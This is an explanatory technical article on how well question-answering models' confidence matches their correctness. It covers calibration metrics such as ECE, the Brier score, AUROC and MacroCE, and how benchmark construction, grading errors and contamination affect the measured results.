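# Calibration of question-answering models: how confidence aligns with correctness on open-domain benchmarks

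## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are correct. Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1, read as the probability that an answer is correct. A question-answering model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, on average or within some range of confidence, and underconfident if its confidence falls short.

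The concept comes from forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on seven out of ten days given a 70% chance of rain. Glenn Brier published a way to score probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Much of the current practice in machine learning goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a small image classifier of a 1998 design with a far deeper one of a 2016 design. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

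Developers of language models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration, though they note that their informal review may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 technical report did include a calibration measure. Most of the evidence therefore comes from separate studies, which differ in how they obtain a model's confidence and what they compute from it.

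### Where a confidence comes from

In open-domain question answering, a system receives a question, such as "Which river runs through Baghdad?", without a passage that contains the answer. Some systems search a large collection such as Wikipedia and extract a span of text from the results; others generate the answer directly from their trained parameters. A grader then marks the answer right (the Tigris) or wrong (the Euphrates, for example). Every measure in this section needs only that mark and a confidence for each question. Short factual answers are usually easy to grade, but there are at least three ways to get the confidence.

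Answer probability is confidence computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to the parts of its answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability; the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If "Tig" has probability 0.8 and "ris" after it 0.95, the answer has probability 0.76.

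Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes out when asked, as a percentage ("Tigris, 90%") or in words ("almost certainly the Tigris"). Anyone can collect it from the model's text, without seeing its internal probabilities. The wording of the request can change the number.

Sampling confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that mean the same as the chosen answer. If a model answers the Baghdad question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and names the Tigris seven times, the Euphrates twice and the Jordan once, its sampling confidence in "the Tigris" is 0.7.

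These numbers can differ for the same model and question. Answer probability belongs to a particular string of words, so "Tigris" and "the Tigris River" each get their own, and long answers tend to get low probabilities because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root of the product, or they divide by the total probability of a list of candidate answers. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) give a multiple-choice example in which the correct option, "devoted", had probability 0.04 and its near-synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. Sampling confidence avoids this problem by counting meanings instead of exact wordings, but it requires running the model many times. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly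 calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so describing a model as "calibrated" is incomplete without specifying the kind of confidence.

The stage of training also matters. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then uses instructions, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Both have token probabilities, but post-training can change them substantially, and its effect on calibration is a separate topic.

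### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. The condition concerns groups of answers. It does not settle whether any single answer is right, and it does not require the model to be accurate, since a model that is right on 10% of questions and always has confidence 0.1 satisfies it. Nor does it separate reasons for doubt. A confidence of 0.5 may reflect an ambiguous question ("Who won the cup?") or a plain gap in knowledge, and the standard measures treat both alike.

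Calibration can only be estimated from a finite test, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

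The rest of this section uses two invented models as examples. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model A has confidence 0.6 in every answer. Model B has confidence 0.9 in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and confidence 0.5 in the other 50, of which 15 are right. On a reliability diagram, Model A appears as a single point on the diagonal. Model B has one point on the diagonal, at confidence 0.9, and another well below the diagonal, at confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.3.

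A reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers fall in each bin. A large gap between confidence and accuracy at 0.2 may come from only three answers, while nine hundred others have a confidence of 0.95, so careful papers print a histogram of confidences beside the diagram.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

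$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins, and $N$ is the number of answers. Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B has no gap in the bin at 0.9. Its bin at 0.5 holds half its answers and has a gap of 0.2, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Model A has the lower ECE, but most readers would prefer Model B. A reader who accepts only Model B's answers at 0.9 gets 50 answers, 45 of them right. Model A's confidence scores give no basis for choosing among its answers, so the reader must accept all 100, 40 of them wrong, or none. As *CALIBER* (2026) observes, a model that reports its average accuracy for every question can look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) make the same point in *Verified Uncertainty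 Calibration* with a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats. Model B's higher ECE still reflects a real fault, because a reader who takes its 0.5 at face value expects 25 right answers and gets 15.

ECE can also miss miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 20 answers at confidence 0.62, of which 16 are right, and 20 at confidence 0.78, of which 12 are right. The first group is underconfident by 0.18 and the second is overconfident by 0.18. Across the bin, average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 28 out of 40, also 0.70. The bin therefore contributes nothing to ECE, although both groups are miscalibrated and the less accurate group has the higher confidence.

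Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also constructed cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image classifier, they measured an error of around 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

Finer bins contain fewer answers each, which makes the measured error more sensitive to chance. A perfectly calibrated model with 25 answers at confidence 0.6 should get 15 right on average, but chance will often produce 13 or 18. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so deviations in either direction add to the error. With 25 answers in a bin, the average gap due to chance is roughly 0.08. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) used simulated models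 with known calibration to show that this dependence on the amount of data is worst for the best-calibrated models. A small difference in ECE between two well-calibrated models on a few hundred questions may therefore be noise.

The result also depends on where the bins are placed. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, noted that neural networks' confidences cluster near the top of the scale, so one or two bins determine the result when all bins have equal width. They recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers. In their image-classification experiments, the best correction method changed with the calibration measure used. If a bin ends at 0.8, moving an answer's confidence from 0.79 to 0.81 can also make the total jump. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this discontinuity among the drawbacks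 of several binned measures.

Some studies report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, often under the plain name "calibration error". It squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS-CE} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \big( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and for the same answers and bins the result is never smaller than ECE. Model A still scores 0, but Model B scores √(0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.14, compared with an ECE of 0.10, so an RMS figure from one paper can't be compared with an ECE from another. Studies usually compute RMS calibration error with the same number of predictions in each bin. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, used 100 per bin, and *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, used 50. RMS calibration error has the same weaknesses as ECE, including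 cancellation and the perfect score it gives Model A.

### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Each of Model A's 60 correct answers has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and each of its 40 wrong answers has 0.36, for an average of 0.24. For Model B, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the 45 correct answers at 0.9, 0.81 for each of the 5 wrong ones, and 0.25 for all 50 answers at 0.5, for an average of 0.17. Lower is better, so Model B has the better Brier score.

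What makes the Brier score attractive to statisticians is that it is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the definition: a rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve the expected score by announcing something other than the true probability, and strictly proper if the true probability is the only announcement that achieves the best expected score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through a case that happens to match Model A. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 and announces 0.6 expects a penalty of

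$$0.6\,(1-0.6)^2 + 0.4\,(0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

If the same person reports 0.65 instead, the expected penalty rises to 0.2425. Under this rule, reporting one's true confidence minimizes the expected penalty, though small misstatements increase it only slightly. ECE does not discourage misreporting in this way, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats. A model with detailed information about each question can ignore it and report its average accuracy every time without increasing its ECE.

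The Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus a remainder that depends on how well the model's confidence levels sort its answers into mostly right and mostly wrong groups. The split is exact for the two invented models because each has only one or two confidence levels. Model A's 0.24 is all remainder (0.6 × 0.4), with no calibration error. Model B's 0.17 is the sum of 0.02 from miscalibration (the square of its RMS error) and a remainder of 0.15. The weakness of the Brier score is that a reader who sees only "0.17" cannot tell whether a model has misleading confidences, poor sorting or simply hard questions. Accuracy affects ECE too. If two models give every answer the same high confidence, the more accurate one scores better, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*.

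Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, and its usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot used to judge detectors of all kinds, but the number has a simple meaning. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

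$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ is that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking at chance level.

Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so it scores 0.50. Model B's 60 correct and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 1,575 pairs, the correct answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. Another 750 pairs are ties, and in the remaining 75 the order is reversed. Counting each tie as half gives (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81.

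AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, not on their size. If Model B's confidences were 0.09 and 0.05 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, its AUROC would still be 0.81, even though answers marked "9%" would be right nine times in ten. AUROC therefore works well for someone who will choose a cut-off from past results, but poorly for someone who wants to read the confidence as a probability.

### Temperature scaling and the case for MacroCE

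The sharpest dispute over these measures within open-domain question answering grew out of a correction method. Temperature scaling takes the raw scores a model gives to its candidate answers and divides them all by one fitted number, the temperature $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

$$\hat{q}_j = \frac{\exp(z_j / T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k / T)}$$

Suppose "Tigris" has a raw score $z$ of 2, "Euphrates" has 0, and there are no other candidates. At $T = 1$, which leaves the scores unchanged, "Tigris" has probability 0.88. At $T = 2$ it has 0.73, and at $T = 0.5$ it has 0.98. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. The candidate with the highest score has the highest probability at any temperature, so accuracy does not change.

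Researchers choose the temperature using a separate set of questions with known answers, usually by maximising the probability of the correct answers. Adjusting this one number often removes most of the measured error. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Si, Zhao and colleagues, in *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), applied the method to systems that search Wikipedia and extract an answer, and argued that its success there was largely an artefact of ECE. After scaling, every confidence on one question set lay between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the system's overall accuracy, and right and wrong answers were mixed at the same confidence levels. The scaled system therefore resembled Model A. A baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on a development set, had the lowest ECE of all the methods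 they compared.

They drew the conclusion that a measure should ask how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and that it should judge each answer individually. The simplest candidate is the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which they call instance-level calibration error. But if a model is right on 95 questions out of 100 and fully confident on all of them, that average is only 0.05, and so is the Brier score, although the model gives no warning of any of its five mistakes. To stop the majority from drowning out the errors that matter most to a user, they average separately over the $n_p$ correct answers and the $n_n$ wrong ones and give both halves equal weight. The result is the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE:

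$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2} \left[ \frac{1}{n_p} \sum_{\text{correct}} (1 - c_i) + \frac{1}{n_n} \sum_{\text{wrong}} c_i \right]$$

The overconfident model with 95 right answers now has a MacroCE of 0.50, since its error is 0 on correct answers and 1 on wrong ones. Model A also scores 0.50, with errors of 0.4 on correct answers and 0.6 on wrong ones. Model B's average error is 0.2 on correct answers and 0.55 on wrong ones, so it scores 0.375. MacroCE therefore ranks Model B above Model A, as the Brier score and AUROC do.

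*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) adopts MacroCE alongside ECE and illustrates the difference with an extreme case. If a wrong answer with confidence 1 and a right answer with confidence 0 fall in the same bin, ECE is 0 and MacroCE is 1. Si and colleagues also have some evidence that the method with the best MacroCE led users to better judgements than temperature scaling did.

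However, their objection to cancellation conflates two different cases. In the bin with 20 answers at 0.62 and 20 at 0.78, cancellation hid a true error, because both groups had the wrong probability. Narrower bins would have exposed it. Model A has no such error if its questions are alike and each answer has a 60% chance of being right. Calling a correct answer at 0.6 "underconfident" by 0.4 then assumes that the proper confidence was 1, when the probability of being right was 0.6. Whether Model A's confidences are at fault depends on whether better information about individual questions was available, and neither ECE nor MacroCE can reveal that.

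### MacroCE as a scoring rule

The main objection to MacroCE is that it is not a proper scoring rule. It replaces the squared differences of the Brier score with absolute ones, which reward exaggeration. Predd and colleagues show this with their earlier example. Under an absolute penalty, the person who believes 0.6 and announces it has an expected loss of 0.48, but announcing 0.65 reduces that to 0.47. Announcing 1 would reduce it to 0.40.

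Averaging right and wrong answers separately does not repair this; it only moves the point at which exaggeration changes direction. Consider a large question set on which a model's overall accuracy is $a$, and one answer with confidence $c$ and a true probability $p$ of being correct. Its expected contribution to MacroCE is proportional to

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{a} + \frac{(1-p)\,c}{1-a}$$

which is a straight line in $c$, so the lowest value always lies at one end of the scale. If $p$ is greater than $a$, the best confidence is 1; if $p$ is smaller than $a$, it is 0. The true probability is never the uniquely best choice unless it is itself 0 or 1. For a system that is right on 35% of its questions, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct gets its best expected MacroCE at full confidence.

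Two variants of Model B illustrate this. Both keep its answers and change only its confidence levels. One corrects Model B's miscalibration by lowering the 0.5 confidence level to 0.3, the true success rate of that group. The other replaces the two confidence levels with 1 and 0.

| Model | Confidence levels | ECE | RMS error | Brier | MacroCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
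| B | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| B, corrected | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| B, all or nothing | 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The all-or-nothing version has by far the best MacroCE of the four, even though it assigns full confidence to five wrong answers and zero confidence to fifteen right ones. The corrected version does better on both the Brier score and ECE. AUROC is the same for all three versions of Model B.

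The formula for MacroCE also simplifies in a telling way. If $\bar{c}^{+}$ is the average confidence on correct answers and $\bar{c}^{-}$ the average on wrong ones, then

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (\bar{c}^{+} - \bar{c}^{-})\big]$$

MacroCE depends only on the difference between the two averages. Subtracting 0.4 from each of Model B's confidences leaves its MacroCE at 0.375 but raises its ECE from 0.10 to 0.30. A model that always reports the same confidence scores exactly 0.50, whether or not that confidence matches its accuracy. MacroCE is therefore closer to a measure of discrimination than to a measure of calibration.

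Si and colleagues were aware of at least part of this. They prefer absolute to squared differences because squaring favours middling confidences, which they consider less useful to someone deciding whether an answer is good. They also acknowledge as a limitation that MacroCE is "not a panacea", since some applications need a middling confidence to convey real uncertainty.

Much of the disagreement is thus about what a confidence is for. If the user will see only "trust this" or "check this", the confidence needs to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and a low MacroCE is a good sign. A user who has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of looking something up needs answers with a confidence of 0.6 to be correct 60% of the time, and for that user MacroCE is misleading. The criticism of ECE applies in both cases, because a low ECE doesn't show whether a model resembles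 Model A or the corrected Model B. Telling them apart also requires a Brier score or an AUROC.

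## The question sets and what they can show

All of these measures depend on the choice of questions and the accuracy of the grading, so a model's apparent calibration can change without any change to the model.

### The sets

Most of the older sets began as reading tests, in which the system receives a passage that contains the answer. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) turned several of them into open-domain sets by keeping the questions and reference answers and discarding the passages. One of these, Natural Questions, is a collection of real Google queries, and they kept only those with an answer of at most five tokens. That leaves out most of the collection, since only about 36% of its examples have any short answer, according to *ReQA* (2019), a study of answer retrieval.

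The people who wrote the questions in TriviaQA and SQuAD knew the answers, whereas people who type a query into Google usually don't. Lee and colleagues note that questions written this way often contain hints that ordinary ones lack. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took its questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, and the sample in the table below identifies L. Frank Baum by his most famous book. SQuAD has a different problem, because its question writers had a particular Wikipedia paragraph in front of them. Low confidence is sensible on the sample question because a reader without that paragraph can't tell what "the divide" refers to.

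HotpotQA questions require reasoning over several paragraphs, according to *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems. PopQA builds questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and records how popular each subject is. FreshQA includes questions about facts that change, and some of its questions rest on a false premise.

The newer sets are harder. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* because they considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current models. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that should not change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers matched.

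Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Near-duplicates matter for calibration because a model that guesses one of these dates confidently will probably guess the others confidently too, yet ECE counts each answer as separate evidence.

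For *Chinese SimpleQA*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft questions from Wikipedia and similar sources, and two human annotators checked each one. For *AA-Omniscience*, which penalises wrong answers in its scoring, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated agent to write questions from professional and academic sources. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so many questions call for calculation more than recall.

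| Set | Size | Source of the questions | Answer format | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 95,956 (open test set: 11,313) | 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | Short; about 93% are Wikipedia titles | What did L. Frank Baum, author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz, call his home in Hollywood? (Ozcot) |
| Natural Questions, open version | 79,168 for training, 3,610 for testing | Google queries | Up to five tokens | What does the zip in zip code stand for? (Zone Improvement Plan) |
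| SQuAD, open version | 78,713 for training, 10,570 for testing | Annotators reading a Wikipedia paragraph | Short span of text | Which AAA club, apart from Southern California's, "chose to simplify the divide"? (California State Automobile Association) |
| HotpotQA | About 113,000 | Crowd workers reading pairs of Wikipedia articles | Short span, or yes/no | Which magazine was started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women? (Arthur's Magazine) |
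| PopQA | About 14,000 | Templates and Wikidata facts | Name or short phrase | What is George Rankin's occupation? (politician) |
| FreshQA | 600 | Human writers | Short; answers need regular updates | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? (changes every year) |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | OpenAI's human trainers | One name, date, number or place | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? (Michio Sugeno) |
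| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | SimpleQA, after cleaning | As SimpleQA, with accepted ranges for numbers | From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree? (University of Massachusetts Amherst) |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 3,000 | Language model, with human checks | Short, in Chinese | What is the atomic number of carbon? (6; an example from the writing rules) |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 on 42 topics | Automated agent, from authoritative publications | Exact name, date or number | What is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton? (24.8) |
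| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Academics and other experts | 76% exact answer, 24% multiple choice | How many paired tendons does a particular sesamoid bone in hummingbirds support? (a number) |

### Questions that earlier models failed

SimpleQA's trainers tried each draft question on four OpenAI models, which for most of the project were all versions of GPT-4. They could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. Humanity's Last Exam had a much stricter filter. A question with an exact answer could go on to human review only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

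A filter of this kind can make a calibrated model look overconfident. A model that gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.8 and gets 800 right has an ECE of 0. If the filter keeps all 200 wrong answers but only 200 of the right ones, accuracy falls to 50% while confidence stays at 0.8, so ECE rises to 0.30. If it keeps only the wrong answers, accuracy falls to zero and ECE rises to 0.80.

Humanity's Last Exam is close to that second case. The four main filtering models score between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, above zero partly because a model may guess differently on a second attempt. At 4% accuracy, nearly any confidence a model gives will be too high. Humanity's Last Exam reports RMS calibration errors of 83–89% for these four models and 50–75% for the other four tested. The filter is only one possible reason for that difference, since the other group includes more capable models,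 and three of its four appeared after the exam was public.

The filter's effect on a model that wasn't used for filtering depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the model that was. Suppose a second model is also right on 80% of the original 1,000 questions and always reports confidence 0.8. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it still scores about 80% on the 400 selected questions and looks calibrated. If its errors are identical, it scores 50%. If it correctly answers 90% of the questions the first model got right and 40% of those the first model got wrong, it scores 65% on the selected set and appears overconfident by 0.15.

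The second model could avoid even this gap by being less confident on the harder questions, since an average confidence of 0.65 on the selected set would match its accuracy there. So if a model that was not used for filtering is overconfident on a filtered set, it is miscalibrated on questions of that kind, although the size of the gap is weak evidence of its calibration on ordinary questions. For the model used for filtering, the gap may be an artefact of selecting questions based on its own mistakes.

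The construction of SimpleQA Verified gives a rough measure of how often a model can answer questions that several others all answer correctly. In the last step, Haas and colleagues removed 73 of 1,073 questions because GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered them correctly. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the filtering, fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly everything, so its score is almost the same as plain accuracy. The fall therefore implies that it had answered about 71 of the 73 removed questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is closely related to Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the overlap may be smaller for an unrelated model.

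The SimpleQA Verified paper also compares each model's score on the new set with its score on the original. GPT-4o, one of the filtering models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another filtering model, lost 4.0 and 4.4. Only o4-mini gained significantly, by 2.9 points. These results suggest a penalty for the filtering models and their relatives, although the Gemini models did not fall significantly, and removing faulty questions pushed all scores up at the same time.

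To build Chinese SimpleQA, He and colleagues generated 10,000 questions and discarded about 37% of them because four models, including GPT-4o, had all answered correctly. GPT-4o scores 59% on the final set. If it had also scored 59% on all the questions that remained after this filter, its accuracy on the original 10,000 would have been about 74%. Later quality checks removed other questions, so this estimate is rough, but the 15-point difference is as large as many reported calibration gaps.

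Wei and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models as a check on SimpleQA, since the filtering didn't use any Claude model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o, and the researchers concluded that the set is probably hard for frontier models generally. That seems right, and the obscurity of the facts is enough to explain it. The comparison doesn't show how much difficulty the filtering added. Measuring that would require scores on the drafts that the trainers rejected.

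### Grading and wrong reference answers

The traditional grader for open-domain questions is exact match. It ignores capital letters and similar details and then demands the same string as one of the reference answers. "Zone Improvement Plan" passes, and "It stands for Zone Improvement Plan" fails. If a grader rejects a fraction $f$ of correct answers and accepts a fraction $g$ of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

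$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,g$$

If a grader marks 10% of correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct ($f = 0.1$, $g = 0$), 90% accuracy is measured as 81%, and a calibrated model appears overconfident by 9 points. At 30% accuracy, the same grader lowers the measured accuracy by only 3 points. The error therefore grows with confidence and bends the upper end of a reliability diagram below the diagonal, as real overconfidence does. Temperature scaling fitted to these grades would make the model underconfident.

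In practice, exact match has rejected more than one in ten correct answers. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a system that retrieves passages and generates an answer from them scored 59.2% on Natural Questions by exact match and 68.9% when people graded its answers, so exact match must have rejected at least 14% of its correct answers. Human grading also changed the ranking of systems. Exact match most underrates models that answer in sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that manual grading raised the performance of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, by nearly 60% on a sample of Natural Questions, enough to match the best existing systems. A calibration study that scored such a model by exact match would mostly have measured how wordy its answers were.

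Most recent studies have another language model grade the response, given the question and the reference answer. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. In a separate check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 answers wrong, 15 of them mistakenly. The grader therefore rejected 15 of roughly 959 acceptable answers, which gives an estimate of 1.6% for $f$.

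Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark the same model responses ten times each, then examined those whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were one common cause of this variation. For example, when asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333. The reference answer was 8,282, and the grader marked the response wrong. The researchers replaced such reference answers with accepted ranges of about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but still required exact matches for small counts. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

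Even a good grader will mark correct answers wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the third trainer's remaining errors on SimpleQA to faults in the questions or reference answers, and so estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. One question asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years. At that error rate, a model that is always right and always certain would score about 97% and appear overconfident by 0.03.

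Haas and colleagues found far more problems. They removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions that remained after they balanced the topics, because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. Their standard was stricter, and they also corrected some answers instead of removing the question. But the filter probably contributed too, since they had preferred questions that all three test models got wrong, and a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. In the example of 1,000 answers, if 20 of the 200 apparent errors were really errors in the reference, they would make up 2% of the original set and 5% of the selected 400.

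Humanity's Last Exam has the strictest filter and the most disputed answers. Its organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers, and a separate review estimated about 18% for the biology, chemistry and health questions. That second figure rises to 25% if a single reviewer's objection is enough to count a question as disputed. Some reviewers who objected may have lacked the contributor's specialist knowledge, so these figures are not strictly error rates.

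For Natural Questions, the nearest equivalent is a human score. *Enhancing Retrieval Performance* (2024) cites an upper bound of 76% F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for people selecting short answers in the original reading task. Much of the shortfall from 100% presumably comes from questions with several defensible answers.

Reference answers also go out of date. A model that correctly names the latest winner of an annual prize is marked wrong if the reference answers date from 2018, and its confidence is then treated as overconfidence. FreshQA updates its answers to deal with this, while SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA ask only for facts that should not change. For example, a SimpleQA question about a character's partner in a television series has to specify the season.

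### Questions in the training data

A model needs the relevant fact in its training data to answer from memory, which is legitimate. Contamination means that the data included the test question together with its answer. TriviaQA is especially prone to this because its questions were on public quiz sites before the dataset existed. Joshi and colleagues knew this in 2017, so when they searched the web for supporting documents, they excluded those sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. A developer who removes the TriviaQA files from the training data may still leave copies of the questions in it.

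Memorised questions usually raise accuracy and confidence together. Suppose a model answers 100 new questions at confidence 0.8 and gets 60 right, for an ECE of 0.20, a Brier score of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.50. If the test also includes 100 memorised questions, all answered correctly at confidence 1, ECE falls to 0.10, the Brier score falls to 0.14 and AUROC rises to 0.81, although the model is no more reliable on new questions. Contamination tends to make a model look better calibrated, whereas filtering and strict grading tend to make it look worse, and a study that uses an old public set with exact match may contain both errors.

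It is hard to establish how common contamination is. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark partly from public sets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They tagged each item's risk of contamination based on its phrasing, the prominence of its subject and how stereotyped its answer is. Of the 867 test items that have an answer, they tagged 531 as "high" risk. They stress that the tags are rules of thumb. The tags can't prove that a given model trained on a given question, and nobody can prove that it didn't if the test set is public.

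Keeping questions secret is a better defence. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam hold back a private set to detect models that have overfitted to the public one, and Jackson and colleagues have released only part of AA-Omniscience. Errors in the reference answers also provide a crude test for memorisation. A model that scored 100% on SimpleQA without searching the web would have matched the benchmark's wrong answers too, which would be hard to explain unless it had memorised them.

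### Which sets still separate current models

A calibration study needs a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. If a model gets 98% of 1,000 questions right, its AUROC depends on only 20 errors, and a few bad reference answers can dominate the result. Wei et al. and Haas et al. both describe TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated for frontier models, and the models of 2026 are stronger than the ones they were describing.

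The older sets remain useful for small open models. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of calibration training, uses TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA alongside SimpleQA. Before that training, its three models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored 16% to 37% on TriviaQA but only 1.4% to 3.2% on SimpleQA. They got so few SimpleQA answers right that a confidence of even 10% would be too high.

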